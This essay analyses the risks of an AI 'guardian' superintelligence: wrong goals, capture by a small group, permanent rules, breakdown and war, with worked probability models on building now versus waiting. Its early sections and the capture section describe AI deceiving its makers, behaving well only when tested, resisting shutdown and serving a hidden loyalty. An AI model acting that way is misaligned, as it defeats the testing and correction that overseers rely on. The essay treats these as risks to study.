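In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) describes a well-meaning team that mistakenly gives a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. The superintelligence then turns the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. He also imagines a subtler failure, in which the world looks desirable but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. A guardian could fail in a similar way. If its only goal were to keep the number of attacks at zero, it could lock everyone up.

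Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such an AI need not be malicious to endanger people. It might have another use for the resources they need to survive. They add that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it.

Testing is much less useful if unsafe guardians can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose half of all proposed guardians are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of the unsafe ones and passes all the safe ones. A guardian that passes is then about 91% likely to be safe. But if all the unsafe ones recognise the test and behave well, they pass too, and the probability stays at 50%.

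People might not be able to switch off a faulty guardian either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning that a very capable AI could have a reason to resist being turned off, because it couldn't achieve its objectives once it was off. A guardian's designers might even want it to resist, since attackers would try to turn it off first.

The best reply is that an AI with good goals would want to keep them. Bostrom argues that a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare the AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Goertzel adds that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology and need not apply to machines. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies to AIs that compete with equals, and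 his AI Nanny would have no equals.

These arguments suggest that good goals would last, but not that designers could get them right. An AI with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to protect them. Bostrom's argument also depends on the AI having a clearly identified top goal, and nobody knows how to find or install one reliably in today's neural networks. Even without rivals, a guardian could still seek more sensors, computers and energy for its work.

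### Capture by a small group

A perfectly obedient guardian would be just as dangerous if the wrong people gave the orders. Seizing a country today takes many helpers, which gives the public some protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government cannot antagonise its forces too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both checks.

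*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group with very advanced AI could carry out a coup without the many human conspirators that coups usually require. Suppose each member of a plot has a 5% chance of giving it away. A plot with 100 members would stay secret less than 1% of the time, but one with five would stay secret 77% of the time.

The plotters might already be in power, in which case *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls it a "self-coup". It adds that a dictator with a totally loyal army of drones and robots could then suppress any uprising. Or the plotters might work for the company that built the system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that describes AI secretly loyal to one person or group. Like a human spy, it would pretend to serve the law while pursuing a hidden agenda.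 A whole AI workforce could consist of copies of a few such systems.

Much of this danger would exist without a guardian, because armies may automate anyway. A guardian might even stop a coup, as it would any other attack. Only the risk it adds should count against it, but that risk could be large. A guardian would have worldwide surveillance and enough force to overrule any government, so anyone who captured it would immediately have power over every country.

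Dividing control of the guardian among several independent bodies would help protect it from capture. But protection against capture conflicts with the need to correct mistakes. If nobody can give the guardian new orders, plotters cannot redirect it, but nobody can repair its goals either. Any procedure for repairing its goals is one that plotters could try to take over.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests that if a superintelligence could provide vast benefits, exactly how they were divided would matter less than whether everyone got a share, because even a tiny share could be enough for a very long and good life. A guardian captured by a generous group could therefore be far better than extinction, but the group would be under no pressure to be generous.

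### Rules that nobody can change

Yudkowsky and colleagues write that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. People have changed their minds about many moral questions since then and will probably do so again. A guardian that enforced the values of 2026 could stop people from acting on what they learned later.

Bad governments usually end because rulers die, soldiers mutiny or crowds fill the streets. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government. A tyranny with a 2% chance of falling each year has about an 87% chance of falling within a century. If a guardian reduced the yearly chance to 0.01%, the chance over a century would be about 1%.

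Rules can also become permanent without a tyrant. Bostrom worries that universal surveillance could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on everyone, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. People who know that everything they say is recorded may also become more guarded and conventional. New moral ideas usually start as the unpopular views of a few people, so this could slow moral progress even if the guardian never punished anyone for an opinion.

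One answer is to give the guardian a very narrow job. Bostrom's argument supports the power to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. A guardian with this mandate in 1800 would have let people settle the argument about slavery themselves, as long as nobody used a catastrophic weapon. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest the more ambitious approach of having the AI do what people would ask for if they knew as much and thought as fast as it did.

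A narrow mandate to stop catastrophic weapons is much easier to check than a claim about what people would want if they were wiser, because outsiders can see whether the guardian acts against anything other than weapons. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a catastrophic weapon, and a frightened government might include encrypted messages or its opponents' computers.

### A single point of failure

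A guardian could also break down, which would do more harm if other defences had lapsed in the meantime. Governments might stop screening DNA orders and guarding laboratories because the guardian made these precautions look wasteful.

Suppose that without the guardian, the yearly rate of catastrophe is 0.008 if ordinary defences are in place and 0.08 if they have decayed. If the guardian stopped working for ten years, the risk over that time would be about 8% in the first case and 55% in the second.

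A guardian could also decline gradually. Bostrom notes that a world government would be further from the people it governs than a national one, and may be more likely to become rigid or drift from the public interest. An AI guardian might avoid the bad habits of a bureaucracy, but it could become worse at recognising danger as technology changed, especially if its designers had forbidden it to improve itself.

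This is probably the easiest of the five dangers to reduce. Software is easy to copy, so guardians could run in several places, and governments could keep other defences as a backup. Copies would protect against fires, power cuts and bombs but not against a flaw they all shared, so the other defences would still matter.

### War over the installation

Other governments might not wait to find out whether a guardian was friendly. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that whoever had a superintelligence could probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists technologies a superintelligence might develop, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A rival government could reasonably see an unfinished guardian as preparation for conquest.

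Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if the guardian serves only its builder, 60 in a war that stops the project, and 5 in sabotage that also stops it. War makes sense only if the government thinks the guardian is more than 60% likely to serve only its builder, but sabotage makes sense above 5%, so even a fairly trusting rival might try it. The builder could then retaliate, and the two countries might end up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

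The danger could begin long before the guardian was ready. An OpenAI paper, *International security*, considers a world where AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, so that ten years of work produce about a century's normal progress. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, the science of detection would have advanced far beyond anything expected in the submarines' lifetime. Such research alone could make a rival lose confidence in its deterrent.

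Rivals who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly have a reason to attack beforehand, while they still can. Some supporters hope that speed will instead prevent a war by leaving rivals little time to react. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the change from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. A shared project would give rivals less to fear, but its members would first have to settle the disputes over vetoes and disarmament that defeated the Baruch Plan.

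### State risk and step risk

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that helps in comparing these dangers with the danger of misuse. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen. A step risk comes from making a transition and generally does not depend on how long the transition takes.

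Building a guardian would mean accepting a one-time risk that it fails (a step risk) to end the ongoing risk of misuse (a state risk). The cumulative risk of misuse grows each year without a guardian, which is a reason to build one soon. The risk that the guardian fails is a reason to wait only if waiting would make it safer.

The article links state risks mainly with nature and step risks mainly with human activity. Misuse is an exception because people cause it, but its risk accumulates over time, as asteroid risk does. A guardian would carry both kinds of risk. A war over installing it would come at the start, but somebody could capture it at any time. If the risk of capture or breakdown were 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk would reach 18% over the AI Nanny's 200-year mandate.

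### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom used this reasoning in 2003 to argue that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and is friendly, it can protect people from nanotechnology when that arrives. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it without that help and then face the risk from superintelligence. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise overall risk.

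Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nanotechnology has a 30% chance if there is no superintelligence to help. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 70% of 80%, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80%, assuming it then prevents a nanotechnology catastrophe.

Yudkowsky (2008) came to the same conclusion in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that friendly AI should help people a great deal in dealing with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would provide enormous computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. He also doubted that people could develop nanotechnological shields before nanotechnological weapons, because defences usually need more sophisticated technology, as with bulletproof vests, which came centuries after guns.

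He preferred to speed up friendly AI because a single well-funded group can do that, while slowing down a dangerous technology requires most people's support and abandoning it usually requires everyone's.

The conclusion assumes that hurrying does not make AI more dangerous. If rushing to finish first raised the chance of failure from 20% to 50%, the chance of survival with superintelligence first would be 50%, below the 56% for the other order. The instructions to take great care and to build as soon as possible can therefore conflict.

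Whether a guardian is worth building also depends on how soon nanotechnology arrives. The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* recalls that in 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology above 70% and expected the disaster between 2003 and 2015. On those figures, even a guardian with a 60% chance of failing would have been worth building. No such disaster happened, and in 2026 the nearest thing to a nanofactory is a laboratory tool that places a few carbon atoms at a time. The post offers to save the world for $1 million a year to mock arguments that combine speculative probabilities with enormous stakes.

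Bostrom's view of the risks seems to have changed. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of his 2014 book, says that he judged the state risk of life before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which is an argument for patience. In the same discussion, Kenzi Amodei raises the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that might explain why nobody sees other civilisations. If most civilisations destroy themselves before they build AI, the state risk could be much higher than Bostrom thought. But the obstacle might equally lie in the distant past, for example in the origin of life, in which case it would be no danger now.

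The order-of-technologies argument also does not apply unchanged to biology or nuclear weapons. People already have both, so they can no longer build superintelligence first. The remaining choice is how long to live with them before trying to build a guardian.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a guardian built now would fail catastrophically 20% of the time, and 50 more years of research would cut this to 10%. Assume that a successful guardian ends all risk from misuse, and that a misuse catastrophe during the wait is as bad as a failed guardian. If *r* is the yearly risk of misuse, the chances of avoiding catastrophe are:

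*build now: 0.8*

*wait 50 years: exp(−50 × r) × 0.9*

Waiting is better if exp(−50 × *r*) is greater than 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89%. This means the risk of a misuse catastrophe during the whole wait has to be below about 11%, or about 0.24% per year.

| Yearly risk of misuse | Build now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 80% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.24% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8% | 80% | 60% |

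If the hazard rate is 0.8% a year, as in the worked example, building a guardian now is clearly better than waiting. If it is 0.04%, as implied by the median biorisk expert's forecast for engineered pathogens, waiting is better. But that forecast leaves out nuclear war. Adding a nuclear risk of 0.1% a year keeps the total below the break-even point, while adding 1% puts it far above. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is not enough evidence to reliably distinguish between these two figures, so we can't tell whether the total risk is above or below the break-even point.

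**Better defences** favour waiting if they arrive early enough. If cleaner air, secure software and other decentralised defences cut the 0.8% risk by about 71%, the risk would fall to the break-even point. If they eventually cut it by 90% but took ten years to install and did nothing before then, waiting would be barely better than building now, with an 80.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If they took 15 years, that chance would be 78%, and building now would be better.

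**If waiting does not make the guardian safer**, it only adds misuse risk. The guardian has a 20% chance of failing whenever it is built, so under these assumptions building it now is better if the yearly risk of a misuse catastrophe is above zero. Waiting might not improve safety if researchers cannot learn much about controlling a superintelligence before they have one. The result also assumes that somebody will eventually build a guardian. Never building one would be better if the risk of a misuse catastrophe over the whole future were below 20%.

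Most of the benefit of waiting might also come early. If ten years of research cut the chance of failure from 20% to 12%, the delay would be worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophic misuse was below about 0.95% a year. If another 40 years of research cut the chance of failure only to 10%, the extra delay would be worthwhile only if the misuse risk was below about 0.06% a year. At a misuse risk of 0.8% a year, it would therefore make sense to wait ten years and then build the guardian.

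A failed guardian could be much worse than a misuse catastrophe. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold would leave most people alive to rebuild, while a hostile guardian might kill everyone or rule for ever. If a guardian's failure were twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe, the break-even point would rise from 0.24% to about 0.58% a year. If it were five times as bad, waiting would be better however high the misuse risk was.

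Finally, waiting may not be possible unless everyone does it. If careless developers might build a hostile superintelligence during the 50 years, *r* has to include their yearly chance of doing so. A chance of 0.25% a year would be enough to make waiting worse, even with no other danger. The case for waiting therefore depends on having a way to stop others from building dangerous AI.

### Whose risk it is to take

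The calculation includes only the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but some people would accept a higher risk for the other benefits superintelligence could bring. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting from the point of view of people who already exist.

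Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, but would live another 1,000 if superintelligence went well. If it had an 80% chance of going well and would otherwise kill them at once, they would live another 800 years on average. By this measure, they should accept up to a 96% chance of death. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom's models allow for this partly by giving each extra year of life less weight than the one before.

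The analysis leaves out future people, none of whom would exist if humanity went extinct. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that a final judgement would have to include other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

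Powerful people may accept more risk than everyone else would want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even bigger gambles. As a result, safety research could sometimes increase the danger. Suppose humanity should accept a risk of at most 5%, but the head of a company would accept up to 20%. The company would not deploy a system with a 40% risk, but it would if research cut the risk to 20%, and everyone would then be exposed to that risk.

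### The hidden costs of governance

Any estimate of *g* includes only the failures that somebody has thought of. An early version of Bostrom's paper said almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger policing and global governance, partly because people already knew them well. Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for new disadvantages.

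Bostrom's published paper briefly discusses the drawbacks, including the loss of useful competition and diversity among states. If one authority set the same rules everywhere, nobody could see whether a different policy worked better in another country. The paper also lists benefits besides protection from catastrophe, such as less crime, more trust, fewer wars and lower military spending.

The downsides of an AI guardian are more likely to surprise us, because nobody has ever lived under an authority that doesn't need soldiers, taxpayers or officials. Bostrom could fairly say that people have studied oppressive governments for centuries and had largely overlooked the argument from dangerous inventions. But the governments they studied were human ones, which depend on all three.

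Suppose a thorough search found new dangers that added ten percentage points to the chance of failure, whether people built the guardian now or later. The break-even point for a 50-year wait would rise only slightly, from 0.24% to 0.27% a year. The new dangers would matter more to the decision whether to build a guardian at all, because the total risk from misuse would have to exceed 30%, instead of 20%, to justify building one now.

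Hanson also thinks existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to fears about nanotechnology. He suggests improving governance first, so that it brings people more benefit and less harm. Those improvements would be useful whether or not anyone later built a guardian.

### Four positions

Those who want **a guardian first** generally expect misuse to become very dangerous and other defences to fail. Torres defends this view in arguing for the supersingleton, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky supported something close to it when they argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. The case for a guardian first is strongest if the yearly risk is well above the break-even point and researchers already know how to make superintelligence fairly safe, but there is little evidence today that either condition holds.

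Goertzel's temporary guardian is meant to reduce the risk of bad rules becoming permanent, though its deadline helps only if the guardian obeys it. It would also give researchers time to work on a safe successor. But it has to be powerful enough to stop everyone else from building something smarter, so it would still carry most of the dangers of wrong goals, capture and war.

Barnett and Scher want stronger human institutions and a halt to the most advanced AI development. This is the natural choice for anyone who thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly go wrong. If the chance of failure were 90% now and 10% after 50 years, waiting would be better as long as the yearly misuse risk was below about 4.4%. That figure is far above the 0.8% in the worked example.

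In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a global treaty restricting AI to be hard to enforce, because the technology would bring such large benefits and competitive advantages. They wrote for the organisation now called MIRI, which has since come to favour a halt. Governments could at least inspect the large data centres that the most advanced AI still depends on, and the handful of factories that can make its chips.

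Supporters of **no central power**, such as Buterin with his d/acc programme, would rely on many independent defences. This avoids nearly all of *g*, but the defences have to keep lowering the risk for as long as civilisation lasts. Suppose they cut the yearly risk to 0.2% at once, and then by 1% of its value every year. The chance of never suffering a misuse catastrophe would be about 82%, compared with 80% if a guardian were built now and 83% if the same defences were used for 50 years before building one. These differences are small enough that someone could reasonably reject a guardian simply because they did not want to be ruled by one.
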